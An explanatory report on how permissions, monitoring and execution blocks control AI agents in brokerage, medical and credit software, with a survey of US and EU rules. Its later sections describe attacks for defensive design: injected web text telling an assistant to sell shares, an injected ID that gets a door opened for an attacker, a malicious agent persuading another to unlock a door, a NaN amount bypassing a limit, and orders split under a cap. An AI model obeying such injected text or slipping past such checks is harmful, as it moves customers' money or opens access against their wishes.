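# Permissions, anomaly monitoring and execution blocks as controls on AI features in regulated software

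## AI features in regulated software and the three controls on them

Firms use permissions, anomaly monitoring and execution blocks to control AI features in regulated software. An AI feature is any function of a software product that uses an AI model, from a chat assistant to a program that operates the product on its own. Permissions limit which of the product's functions the AI feature can call. Anomaly monitoring flags activity that breaks a rule or departs from a record of normal use. An execution block lets the AI feature prepare an action that the law regulates, such as a share sale or a prescription, but not put it into effect.

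### What makes the software regulated

The word "regulated" refers more to what people do through the software than to its code. A brokerage program, for example, draws price charts, stores notes and places orders. Drawing a chart carries few duties, but placing an order is a regulated action, meaning that law or a regulator sets who may do it, how they must do it, or what record they must keep. Refusing credit and signing a prescription are also regulated actions. The firm is responsible for a regulated action whether a person or software performs it.

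The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms in the United States. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) states that FINRA's rules and the securities laws apply to generative AI "just as they apply when firms use any other technology or tool". One FINRA rule requires every firm to run a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business, and a firm that adds an AI assistant has to supervise the assistant too.

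It is less clear how much changes once the AI can act. In *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025), the law firm Snell & Wilmer read the report to mean that a brokerage's supervision and record-keeping duties shift materially at that point. FINRA itself says only that firms "may wish to consider" whether autonomous systems raise new supervisory questions.

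### Answering, drafting and acting

An AI feature that answers questions reads data and returns text. For example, it can tell a customer that most of their account is in one company's shares. A feature that drafts produces something a person could use, such as a filled-in order form, but the draft has no effect until somebody uses it. A feature that acts changes a record, sends a message or moves money. An AI agent is a system that chooses its own steps and carries them out by calling software functions.

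*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, sorted 177,436 publicly available functions for agents into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyse it, and action tools that modify something outside the model. The study counts editing a file as an action. By this definition, an assistant that saves a draft order in a brokerage's database has already acted, even though no shares have been traded, but what matters to a regulated firm is the later point when the order takes effect.

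Stein found that action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of this happened in software development, which accounts for 90% of downloads, and a download does not prove that anyone used the tool. In finance, the number of public servers through which an agent can make a payment rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. In medicine, Stein found tools that process images but typically none that authorise prescriptions, though private systems may go further.

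Brokerages started cautiously. FINRA's 2025 survey work found that firms used generative AI mostly to summarise documents and extract information from them. A year later, a quarter of member firms report using it, twice the earlier share, according to Almazora (2026) in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. Firms have begun to explore agents ranging from conversational assistants to systems that devise trading strategies and execute the trades, according to *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by Ruppert, a FINRA executive.

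### Tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

A language model only produces text. To let it take actions, a developer gives it a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the form its inputs must take. A tool call is the model's request to use one of these functions. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". Ordinary software outside the model reads the request, runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. The model may then make another call, and the loop continues until it produces a final answer or stops for another reason.

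All three controls depend on the gap between request and execution. The code that carries out a call can refuse, record or postpone it. That code usually belongs to the firm that built the product, but for a few functions, such as web search, Anthropic runs it on its own machines. A firm that relies on those functions has to take Anthropic's checks into account.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI models find and call functions in other software. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, every new data source previously needed its own custom connection. The standard's documentation compares MCP to a USB-C port, which lets many devices use the same shape of plug. A company runs an MCP server that offers functions, and an AI application connects as a client, requests a list of the functions and calls them. The maintainers of the Model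 Context Protocol (2026) counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits in July 2026.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification's *Tools* (2026), the part that covers function calls, requires servers to check inputs, enforce access controls and limit the rate of calls. It recommends, but does not require, that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and log what the tools did. An application can therefore conform to MCP without asking anyone before it sends a call. A brokerage that wants a person to approve every sale has to build that requirement into its own systems.

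### One request, from sentence to log

Suppose a customer opens the assistant in a brokerage's app and types "reduce my risk". The customer owns 400 shares of one company and little else.

1. The app sends the sentence to the model, along with descriptions of the functions that the assistant may call. Permissions are already at work, because the brokerage has left some functions off the list.
2. The model emits a tool call for the customer's holdings. With the call goes a credential: a password, key or token that proves to a system who or what is calling it. At an enforcement point, the place in the software that allows or refuses calls, a check compares the request with what the credential covers. The check passes and the list of holdings comes back.
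3. The model emits a second call, to a function named `prepare_order`: sell 100 shares. The enforcement point checks whether the assistant may prepare orders in this account, and perhaps whether it may prepare one of this size.
4. The order system stores the sale as a draft. The execution block sits here. The assistant's credential does not cover `submit_order`, the function that sends an order to market, and the brokerage has left no other route to it.
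5. The app shows the draft to the customer, who accepts, changes or discards it. This is the approval step. If the customer accepts, the order system sends the sale on the strength of the customer's own login.
6. At every stage the software writes the call, the check and the decision to a log. Monitoring reads the log as it grows, or afterwards, and flags what looks unusual, such as a hundred customers' assistants preparing the same sale within a minute.

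Permissions therefore act before a call runs, the execution block acts after an action is prepared but before it takes effect, and monitoring works during or after the action. This timing determines what harm each control can prevent. A refused call or a discarded draft causes the customer some delay. If a flag arrives after step 5, the shares have already been sold, unless the brokerage has arranged to hold flagged orders.

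The execution block in step 4 relies on a withheld permission, but it differs from a plain permission limit because the sale can still go ahead. A permission limit only removes a function from the assistant, whereas an execution block lets the assistant do the first part of the work and reserves the rest for a person. MCP can support this by letting a server respond to a call with a request for the user's confirmation, after which the client resends the call with the answer attached. This is an execution block only if the AI feature cannot supply the answer itself.

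The example also shows that holding a credential is different from having authority. A valid credential identifies the caller, but it doesn't establish that this customer wanted this sale, and "reduce my risk" mentions no sale at all. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats the tool call as the point at which software should check both identity and authority. It traces authority from the user, through the firm that deploys the agent, to the agent and then to the function it calls. Either the user or the firm can be the limit on that authority. A customer may ask for something the brokerage forbids, or may have no right to use a function that the brokerage offers.

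### What the controls guard against

The most obvious danger is that the model makes a mistake, such as reading 100 as 1,000 or picking the wrong company out of two with similar names. The enforcement point blocks the order for 1,000 if it exceeds the size limit, and the approval step gives the customer a chance to notice the wrong name.

The execution block is less effective against misuse by a user, because the person who approves the action may be the one misusing the assistant. A broker's employee could ask it to pull up the accounts of people who are not the employee's clients. The user may also be an impostor. Almazora reports FINRA's finding that criminals increasingly steal the logins of brokers' representatives and use them to push up the prices of small stocks. Each login opens every account the representative handles, so an assistant working under a stolen login could reach all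 of them, and the thief would approve each order. Narrow permissions reduce the number of accounts within reach, and monitoring may spot the unusual pattern of trades.

Prompt injection is manipulation by outside text, in which a model takes words in a document, message or web page as an instruction. If the assistant looks up news about the customer's company before step 3, a page could contain a line telling it to sell everything and buy some obscure stock. Surapani and colleagues describe this as untrusted content borrowing the user's authority, since the resulting call carries a valid credential. The model has no built-in way to tell instructions from the other text it reads. It predicts the next fragment from all the text so far, as staff of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained in Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*,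 and the fault may never be fully curable. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* therefore advises designers to reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do, and to reconsider using a model at all if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Regulators have arrived at similar sets of controls. FINRA's latest suggestions, as Almazora summarises them, include narrow system access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. On a strict reading, the last item would rule out even the draft that the assistant writes into the order system in step 4. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from five countries issued joint guidance on agents. In its announcement, the American agency CISA (2026) named privilege escalation (a program gaining more access than intended) and gaps in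 accountability among the risks.

### Why training and filtering are different

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and ignore injected instructions, and they filter their output. These measures help, but they act on what the model tends to do or on the wording of its output, while permissions and execution blocks limit what that output can cause. Stein makes the same distinction between the underlying model, which determines how inclined an agent is to misbehave, and the available tools, which determine whether that inclination leads to harmful action.

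Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* why security engineers want more than training. A model trained never to do something will still do it with some probability, which depends on the input and its context. If it correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can search for the other 1%, and automation makes that search easier. A check that compares a credential with a list can contain bugs, but it gives the same answer on every attempt, and clever phrasing in a news article will not change that answer.

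A filter also has difficulty judging regulated actions by their text. The words "Sell 100 shares" are harmless, but whether the order is proper depends on whose account it is for and who agreed to it, which the text doesn't show.

Monitoring fits this category less well, because its judgments are often statistical too and a flag limits nothing until a person or a program acts on it. Permissions and execution blocks have a different weakness, because they need an interface where the action has a name. The order system in the example offers `prepare_order` and `submit_order` as separate functions, so a rule can treat them differently. When an agent operates a screen with mouse clicks, rules can refer only to clicks, and Christodorescu and colleagues point out that rules written at that level are brittle. Stein's figures suggest that this problem is growing, since general-purpose tools, such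 as those that control a browser or run arbitrary code, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads over the study period.

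## Which actions the law reserves for an accountable person

In regulated software, the law largely determines which actions an execution block must stop. Few laws explicitly require a person to perform a regulated action. Some require a named person's signature, while others allow a computer to act if the firm checks the action beforehand, explains it afterwards or gives the affected person a way to contest it. In the United States, for example, a bank may let software refuse a loan, but a doctor must sign a morphine prescription personally.

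### Signatures that belong to one person

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines and medical devices. Its rules on electronic records and signatures, 21 CFR Part 11, date from 1997. Other FDA rules, not Part 11, specify which records need a signature. For instance, a drug manufacturer's master production record, which sets out how the plant makes each batch, needs signatures from the person who prepared it and a second person who checked it independently.

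Part 11 defines what counts as a signature on an electronic record. Each signature must be unique to one individual, and the company may never reassign it. The signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. The software must bind the signature to the record so that nobody can easily copy it onto another record. Unless the signature relies on biometrics, it needs at least two components, such as a user name and a password, and only its owner may use it.

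An AI feature could therefore fill in every field of a production record, but it could not sign. If a developer stored a supervisor's user name and password so that the assistant could finish the job, the record would show approval by somebody who may never have seen it. Part 11 doesn't mention AI, but that arrangement would break its rule on genuine owners. The regulation doesn't specify how carefully the signer must read, however. Someone who signs several records in one sitting has to give both components only for the first, so a supervisor could approve forty drafts by typing a password forty times and still comply.

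The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which registers doctors to prescribe controlled substances such as opioids, has stricter rules in 21 CFR Part 1311. To sign an electronic prescription, the doctor must use two of three factors: something they know, such as a password; something they are, such as a fingerprint; and something they have, such as a token separate from the computer. The doctor must keep sole possession of the token. The software must list the prescriptions for one patient at a time, and the doctor marks the ones that are ready. The same screen shows a notice that completing the two-factor step is a legal signature.

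Part 1311 also divides the work much as an execution block does. The doctor or the doctor's agent may enter the data, but only the doctor may sign. The DEA wrote "agent" with nurses and office staff in mind, and the rule doesn't address drafts written by AI. Since it reserves signing for the doctor but not data entry, it seems to allow an AI feature to draft the prescription.

Who may prescribe other drugs depends more on state law, which can be less strict. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic can renew certain routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot excludes controlled substances.

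### Checks before an order reaches the market

Securities law takes a different approach, because exchanges handle far more orders than people could sign. Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers with direct access to a market to have systems that reject orders that would exceed a customer's pre-set credit limit, orders whose price or size falls outside set bounds, and apparent duplicates. The systems must also block trades in securities that the customer or the broker may not trade. The broker must keep these checks under its "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception for sharing some of them with another registered broker. It therefore cannot rely only on a customer's or software vendor's assurance that an agent checks its own orders.

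Under this rule, the accountable person is the broker's chief executive, who must certify once a year that the controls comply. Nobody has to review individual orders. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, whose software flooded the market with unintended orders in 2012.

Rule 15c3-5 would therefore allow the assistant in the earlier example to sell the customer's 100 shares on its own. But FINRA's Rule 3260 bars a brokerage from exercising discretion in a customer's account unless the customer has authorised a named individual in writing. If the assistant placed an order straight after "reduce my risk", it would arguably be exercising discretion that the customer had not given to any named individual. If the customer first accepts a specific draft order, the customer makes the decision.

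### Reasons owed to the applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, govern refusals of credit in the United States. A lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant fell short of an internal standard or scored too low isn't enough. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026).

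None of this requires a person to make the decision, but the lender must be able to find out how it was made. That is harder when several agents contribute. One may fetch documents, another weigh them, and a third combine the results. The lender then has to know which document contributed which factor.

Guda and colleagues describe the problem in a system they deployed to check the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. The software logged its tool calls, but nobody could trace them to the cases they belonged to. An outdated policy had also stayed among the documents the agents consulted, so the agents demanded extra verification from customers who no longer needed it. Internal audit found both failures, which adversarial testing had missed. Neither involved an attacker or an action outside the agents' permissions. This is one team's account of its own system, so it doesn't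 establish how common such failures are.

The legal duty also adds to the consequences of a successful prompt injection. If a line hidden in an applicant's document changes the outcome to a refusal, the lender's letter lists the factors the lender believes it applied, and the letter is inaccurate even if nobody discovers the attack. In a 2023 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders that use AI not to pick reasons from a standard checklist unless those were the real reasons. It withdrew the circular in May 2025, but Guda and colleagues point out that the duty is in Regulation B, which the Bureau's 2026 amendments left unchanged on this point.

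### Limits on decisions by machine alone

European law comes closer to a general right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

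The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A human reviewer is then needed only after the decision and only if the applicant asks, so a lender can comply without an approval step. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to make clear that a contract can justify an automated decision even if a human could have made it.

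The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The required measures depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 26 requires the deployer, the firm that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority".

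Neither article requires anyone to approve each output. A bank could therefore satisfy Article 14 with a credit-scoring system that runs by itself while a competent employee watches it and can switch it off. The Act requires approval of each output only for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

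The European Commission's overview *AI Act* lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as a high-risk use. The Act's own list also covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It doesn't include share trading, so the brokerage assistant would normally fall outside the duties for high-risk uses.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. The Act originally set August 2026 for the listed uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended it. According to its preamble, late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made the burden on companies heavier than lawmakers expected. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, now gives 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. By October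 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards that companies need to show compliance. Article 22 of the GDPR, however, has applied since 2018.

### When advice counts as a decision

Many firms try to comply with these rules by having the AI feature make a recommendation and an employee make the decision. Whether this complies depends on what the employee does with the recommendation.

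The EU's Court of Justice considered this question in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. When she asked SCHUFA for details, it told her the score and broadly how scoring works, but withheld the rest as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

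In December 2023 the court rejected that argument. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when agreeing, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was low. The EU judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

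The ruling concerned two separate companies, but its reasoning also matters for an approval step inside one firm. Suppose a bank's assistant labels each application "accept" or "decline", and a loan officer confirms the label. If the officers confirm almost every "decline", an applicant could argue that the label was the actual decision. European data protection authorities had already advised in 2018 that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result.

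The bank's logs would show how often officers disagreed with the assistant, but a low rate is ambiguous because officers who check every file also rarely disagree with an accurate assistant. To defend itself, the bank would need evidence of the checking, such as how long officers spent on a file, what they opened, and whether they caught errors that the bank had planted. Research on human reviewers, covered in a later section, gives reason to doubt that a person's presence alone ensures a real check.

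The FDA draws its line between advice and decision for another purpose, which is to determine whether software is a medical device. A 2016 statute exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, provided that it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as treatment guidelines.
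3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The conditions are law, but the FDA's guidance on interpreting them is not binding. In the 2022 version, the FDA treated software that gave one specific answer instead of a set of options as failing the third condition. In the January 2026 revision, the agency says it does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions.

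That makes the fourth condition more important. An assistant that recommends a dose might show the patient's kidney function, the guideline it applied and the studies behind the guideline, and a doctor could check each of these. Urgent decisions are harder to fit within this condition, because a doctor with seconds to act has no time to check. Language models can also write fluent reasons that do not match what produced the recommendation, and a doctor who finds them convincing may not have reviewed its basis at all. A lender that asks a model to explain a credit refusal has the same problem under Regulation B.

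The two tests can give different answers about the same kind of product. The FDA looks at what the developer intends and what the screen shows, so the dosing assistant could remain exempt even if every doctor in a hospital accepted its advice unread. The SCHUFA test depends on how the recipient uses the output, so even a well-documented credit score can be a decision if lenders follow it almost automatically. To claim that its AI feature only advises, a firm therefore needs to show users enough to review each recommendation and, at least in Europe, to have a person who actually does so.

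### What binding rules require of each control

The rules differ in how much they prescribe for permissions, monitoring and execution blocks. Regulation B prescribes none of the three and mainly affects what the lender records.

| Rule | Permissions | Monitoring | Execution block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR Part 11 (US drug and device records) | Only authorised people may use the system, and it checks their authority to sign or alter a record | The system must detect attempts to misuse passwords and report them urgently | Only the signature's owner may sign |
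| 21 CFR Part 1311 (US controlled substances) | Granting someone the right to sign takes two people | The software analyses its audit trail daily, and staff report security incidents within one business day | Only the registered prescriber may sign |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 (US market access) | Only approved people and accounts may trade, within pre-set limits | Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of executed trades | None for an order within the limits |
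| GDPR Article 22 (EU) | None | None | Human intervention on request, where the firm relies on a contract or consent |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 (EU, from December 2027) | None | The deployer monitors the system and keeps its logs for at least six months | A person must be able to stop the system, but need not approve each output |

The monitoring duties in the American rules cover stolen passwords, tampering and completed trades. An AI feature that behaves strangely may trigger none of them if it works under a valid login and stays within its limits. A firm that wants to detect such behaviour has to decide for itself what counts as unusual.

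### Guidance on agents in December 2026

American financial regulators have addressed AI agents mainly through guidance. FINRA first addressed them in its 2026 oversight report, published on 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The report's chapter on the subject, *GenAI*, warns that agents may exceed the authority a user meant to give them and that their many steps can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to put a human in the loop, how to track the agent's actions, and how to restrict them. These suggestions include all three controls but are not binding. Firms remain bound by the existing rules, including the duty to supervise under Rule 3110.

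The January 2026 post by Ruppert has even less legal force, since its disclaimer states that it creates no new requirements or new interpretations of existing ones. Some of the agents it describes review alerts and trading activity for signs of market manipulation, so firms are also considering AI for the monitoring itself. FINRA's more recent suggestions, which Almazora summarised, are more specific and include keeping agents out of trading systems, but they are not requirements either.

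In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the 2011 federal guidance on how banks should test and oversee the models they rely on. The new guidance is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope as "novel and rapidly evolving", though the earlier guidance might have covered agents. Even for the models the new guidance covers, a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it.

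The guidance's new scope covers models, which it defines as complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates, and excludes simple rule-based software. A conventional statistical anomaly detector would probably count as a model, although the agent it monitors would not. A permission check is also excluded because it is a fixed rule.

The three agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". The request would collect comments without setting rules. It was still a plan when Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) covered it in May, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

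The OCC has meanwhile filled part of the gap itself. On 4 November 2026, it announced a framework for its examiners in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following a recent executive order, the bulletin uses "super intelligence" for what American law had called artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) advises examiners to give more weight to the consequences of failure and to how much a bank has handed over to the software than to how sophisticated the software is. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

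Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what examiners may look for. A bank may record which data an agent can reach, which actions it can take and when a person must review them. The framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene in practice. Banks may choose between them according to the stakes, the volume of actions and whether an action can be reversed. The law firm stresses that none of this is an enforceable requirement.

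By July 2026, federal examiners were asking banks about AI governance, outside vendors and kill switches in routine examinations (Tolomia, 2026, *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own questions and risk tiers (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A bank without a way to halt an AI agent may not be breaking any specific rule on AI, but it will have to explain to examiners why it lacks one.

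European drug regulators published draft Annex 22 in July 2025. It would add AI to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, which inspectors use to judge whether a medicines plant meets the legal standard. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the draft says generative AI and large language models should not be used in critical applications, which PharmTech (2026) describes as manufacturing decisions that affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. This would be stricter than an execution block, because the model could not contribute to the critical step even if a qualified person approved the result. The draft would allow such models in less critical work, with a qualified person responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

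The final text may drop that exclusion. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) found some support for allowing generative AI when it consulted on the draft, and it held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather expert evidence. In August, PharmTech reported that the agency was reconsidering after objections from industry. According to Scilife, a software vendor, the inspectors' work plan set a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending a final text to the European Commission. The ban on generative models in critical manufacturing remains a proposal until the Commission adopts a text.

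## How permissions limit what an AI feature can do

Most of these rules leave the firm to decide which functions an AI feature may call, and the firm implements that decision through permissions. A permission consists of a caller, an operation, an object and a set of conditions. In the permission "the assistant may prepare orders in account 1047 while the customer is logged in", the caller is the assistant, the operation is preparing an order, the object is the account, and the condition is the live login. The software allows a call if a permission matches its caller, operation and object and the conditions hold at that moment. A permission that leaves out the object covers every account.

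Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the classic design principles for protecting information in computers in a 1975 paper. Least privilege means that a program should hold only the permissions its current task needs. Complete mediation means that every call to a function must pass through the enforcement point. They also recommended refusing access by default, so that a forgotten rule blocks a legitimate request instead of leaking information.

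Least privilege, which means giving an AI feature only the permissions it needs, limits the damage a mistake can do, but only if every action is checked against those permissions. If a brokerage's assistant can prepare orders through a function that checks them but can also run any command on the order database, the check protects very little because the assistant can bypass it.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent's job changes with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a developer who tells an agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the developer then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer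 needs permission to write. A person or program has to work out the new permissions from a request in ordinary English.

### Roles, attributes and tokens

The simplest method is to assign permissions by role. The firm defines a role such as "support assistant", attaches permissions to it, and gives the role to certain callers. When a call arrives, the check looks up the caller's role and tests whether that role permits the requested operation. This is easy to administer, but the role grants the same permissions for every customer and every task. Surapani and colleagues consider roles too coarse for deciding individual calls by an agent.

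An attribute-based check uses facts about the caller, the object, the operation and the circumstances, so it is only as reliable as those facts. A hospital could let an assistant read a patient's record only if the patient has an appointment that day with the doctor using the assistant. The hospital can confirm the appointment in its own scheduling system, but it has no such source for the purpose of the request. If the purpose comes from the model's output, the model can affect whether its own request is allowed. Surapani and colleagues therefore expect firms to combine methods, using roles for broad entitlements and attributes for particular calls.

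Software usually passes permissions between systems in a token. When the customer logs in, a server issues a token that lists a scope (the operations and data it covers) and an expiry time. The assistant's software attaches the token to each call, and the receiving system checks that the token is genuine, has not expired, and has a scope that covers the call. A fixed API key works for anyone who holds it until somebody replaces it.

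Permission scopes are often too broad for an agent. In OAuth, the usual standard for letting one application act for a user in another, a scope such as `files.read` doesn't specify which files, for which task or how many times. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token carry the details of one transaction, which helps if the receiving system checks them. Tokens can also outlast their tasks, as when an hour-long token remains valid for 59 minutes after a one-minute task. Surapani and colleagues suggest issuing authority only when a specific call needs it.

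### Acting for the customer or through a shared account

An assistant can call the order system with a token derived from the customer's login, which lets the order system refuse requests for other customers' data. It can instead use a service account, which belongs to the software and usually has access to every customer's data, so the order system usually can't refuse those requests.

Suppose the model puts the wrong account number in a call to the order system. If the call uses the customer's token, the order system refuses it because the token doesn't cover that account. If the call uses a service account, whose credential covers all accounts, the order system won't refuse it, and the only protection is whatever check the developer put in the assistant's own code. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with wide authority uses it on behalf of someone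 who lacks it.

A service account also makes the log less useful, because the order system records the software's name instead of the customer's. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems.

Some work, such as an overnight job that runs when no customer is logged in, has to use a service account. A customer's token can also be too broad. The customer is allowed to change the linked bank account or close the brokerage account, but the assistant doesn't need either permission to suggest a sale. A sensible design lets the assistant do only what both this customer's permissions and the brokerage's rules for assistants allow.

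### Five levels of access

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a firm can apply least privilege to an agent. The brokerage could use all of them.

| Level | What the firm limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Which functions the model can see | `prepare_order` is on the list and `transfer_cash` is not |
| Step | Which function it may call now | `prepare_order` becomes available only after the assistant has read the holdings |
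| Arguments | Which values a call may contain | This customer's account, and no more than $500 |
| Data returned | How much of the result reaches the model | Share names and quantities, without the customer's tax number |
| Delegation | What the assistant may pass to another agent | An agent that reads the news gets no access to the account |

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) treats the tools an agent can see at each step as temporary authority. An agent that summarises an email does not need to send, forward or delete one. If it can see those functions while it reads an attacker's message, safety depends on the model refusing to use them. The paper's system hides a risky tool until the task requires it and the system has recorded authorisation from a trusted source, such as the user's confirmation. The software must also reject calls to hidden tools,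 because a model can try to call a function that isn't on its list.

On Iyer and Babu's own benchmark, this design eliminated the high-risk calls that injected text was meant to trigger, and tests with seven commercially hosted and open models showed the same pattern. It stopped working when attackers could forge the authorisation through the injected text. It also doesn't prevent bad arguments from being passed to a tool once that tool is available.

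*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that shows why a call's arguments need their own check. A homeowner asks an agent to let their daughter in, using the ID in a recent message. The agent runs on CaMeL, a security design that fixes the sequence of calls before the agent reads any outside text. The agent follows the correct sequence, reading the message and then granting access to the front door. But an attacker has added a line with a different ID to the message, so the agent grants access to the attacker. Checking the ID against a list of people the homeowner had already approved would have stopped the call.

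Limiting returned data is difficult when the agent can combine sources. An agent with permission to read each of someone's calendar, location and contacts may infer a fact that none of them contains. Surapani and colleagues list limits on such combinations among the main unsolved problems.

When one AI agent delegates a task to another, software can check that the second agent receives no permission the first one lacks. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that this check needs no AI model. But the check doesn't cover agents that already have their own permissions. Ji and colleagues installed a malicious web-search agent beside an agent that controlled a smart lock. The search agent had no access to the lock, so it sent a message asking the lock agent to open the door, and the lock agent did.

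### A brokerage rule and three calls

The brokerage from the earlier example could write its permission for preparing orders like this:

```
allow prepare_order when
    the account belongs to the logged-in customer
    and the share is on the brokerage's approved list
    and the order value is above $0 and at most $500
    and the customer's session is live
otherwise refuse
```

Suppose the customer's shares trade at $4 and are on the approved list, and the session is live. The assistant makes three calls.

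| Call | Account | Order value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell 100 shares | The customer's | $400 | Allowed |
| Sell 1,000 shares | The customer's | $4,000 | Refused, over $500 |
| Sell 100 shares | Another customer's | $400 | Refused, wrong account |

The model may have misread 100 as 1,000 in the second call, and a line in a web page may have caused the third. The result of the check is the same whatever the cause. The allowed sale could still be bad for this customer, because none of the four conditions tests for that.

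The check's result depends on where it gets its facts. The account must come from the login and the price from the brokerage's market data. If the model supplied the order value, it could label a sale of 1,000 shares as $400 and pass the check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) sets a strict version of this requirement, under which no part of the rule may come from a model's output at any stage, including when somebody first writes it.

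Small coding details can also defeat a permission check. An early version of ScopeGate, a checker built by Mellafe Zuvic, refused a payment if the amount was greater than the limit. But testing whether the special value NaN ("not a number") is greater than any number returns false, so a payment with an amount of NaN passed. The corrected version requires the amount to be a finite number within the permitted range, and it refuses the payment if anything goes wrong during the check.

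The $500 limit also applies to each order separately. Four orders of $400 would sell the customer's entire holding of 400 shares without breaking the rule. To prevent this, the order system has to keep a running total and refuse orders that would push the total past a daily limit.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is weaker

If the brokerage put the four conditions in the assistant's prompt instead, an instruction such as "Never prepare an order above $500" would make a larger order less likely but, like training, couldn't rule one out. The check in code runs after the model produces its call, so it blocks a larger order even if an attacker has manipulated the model into requesting one.

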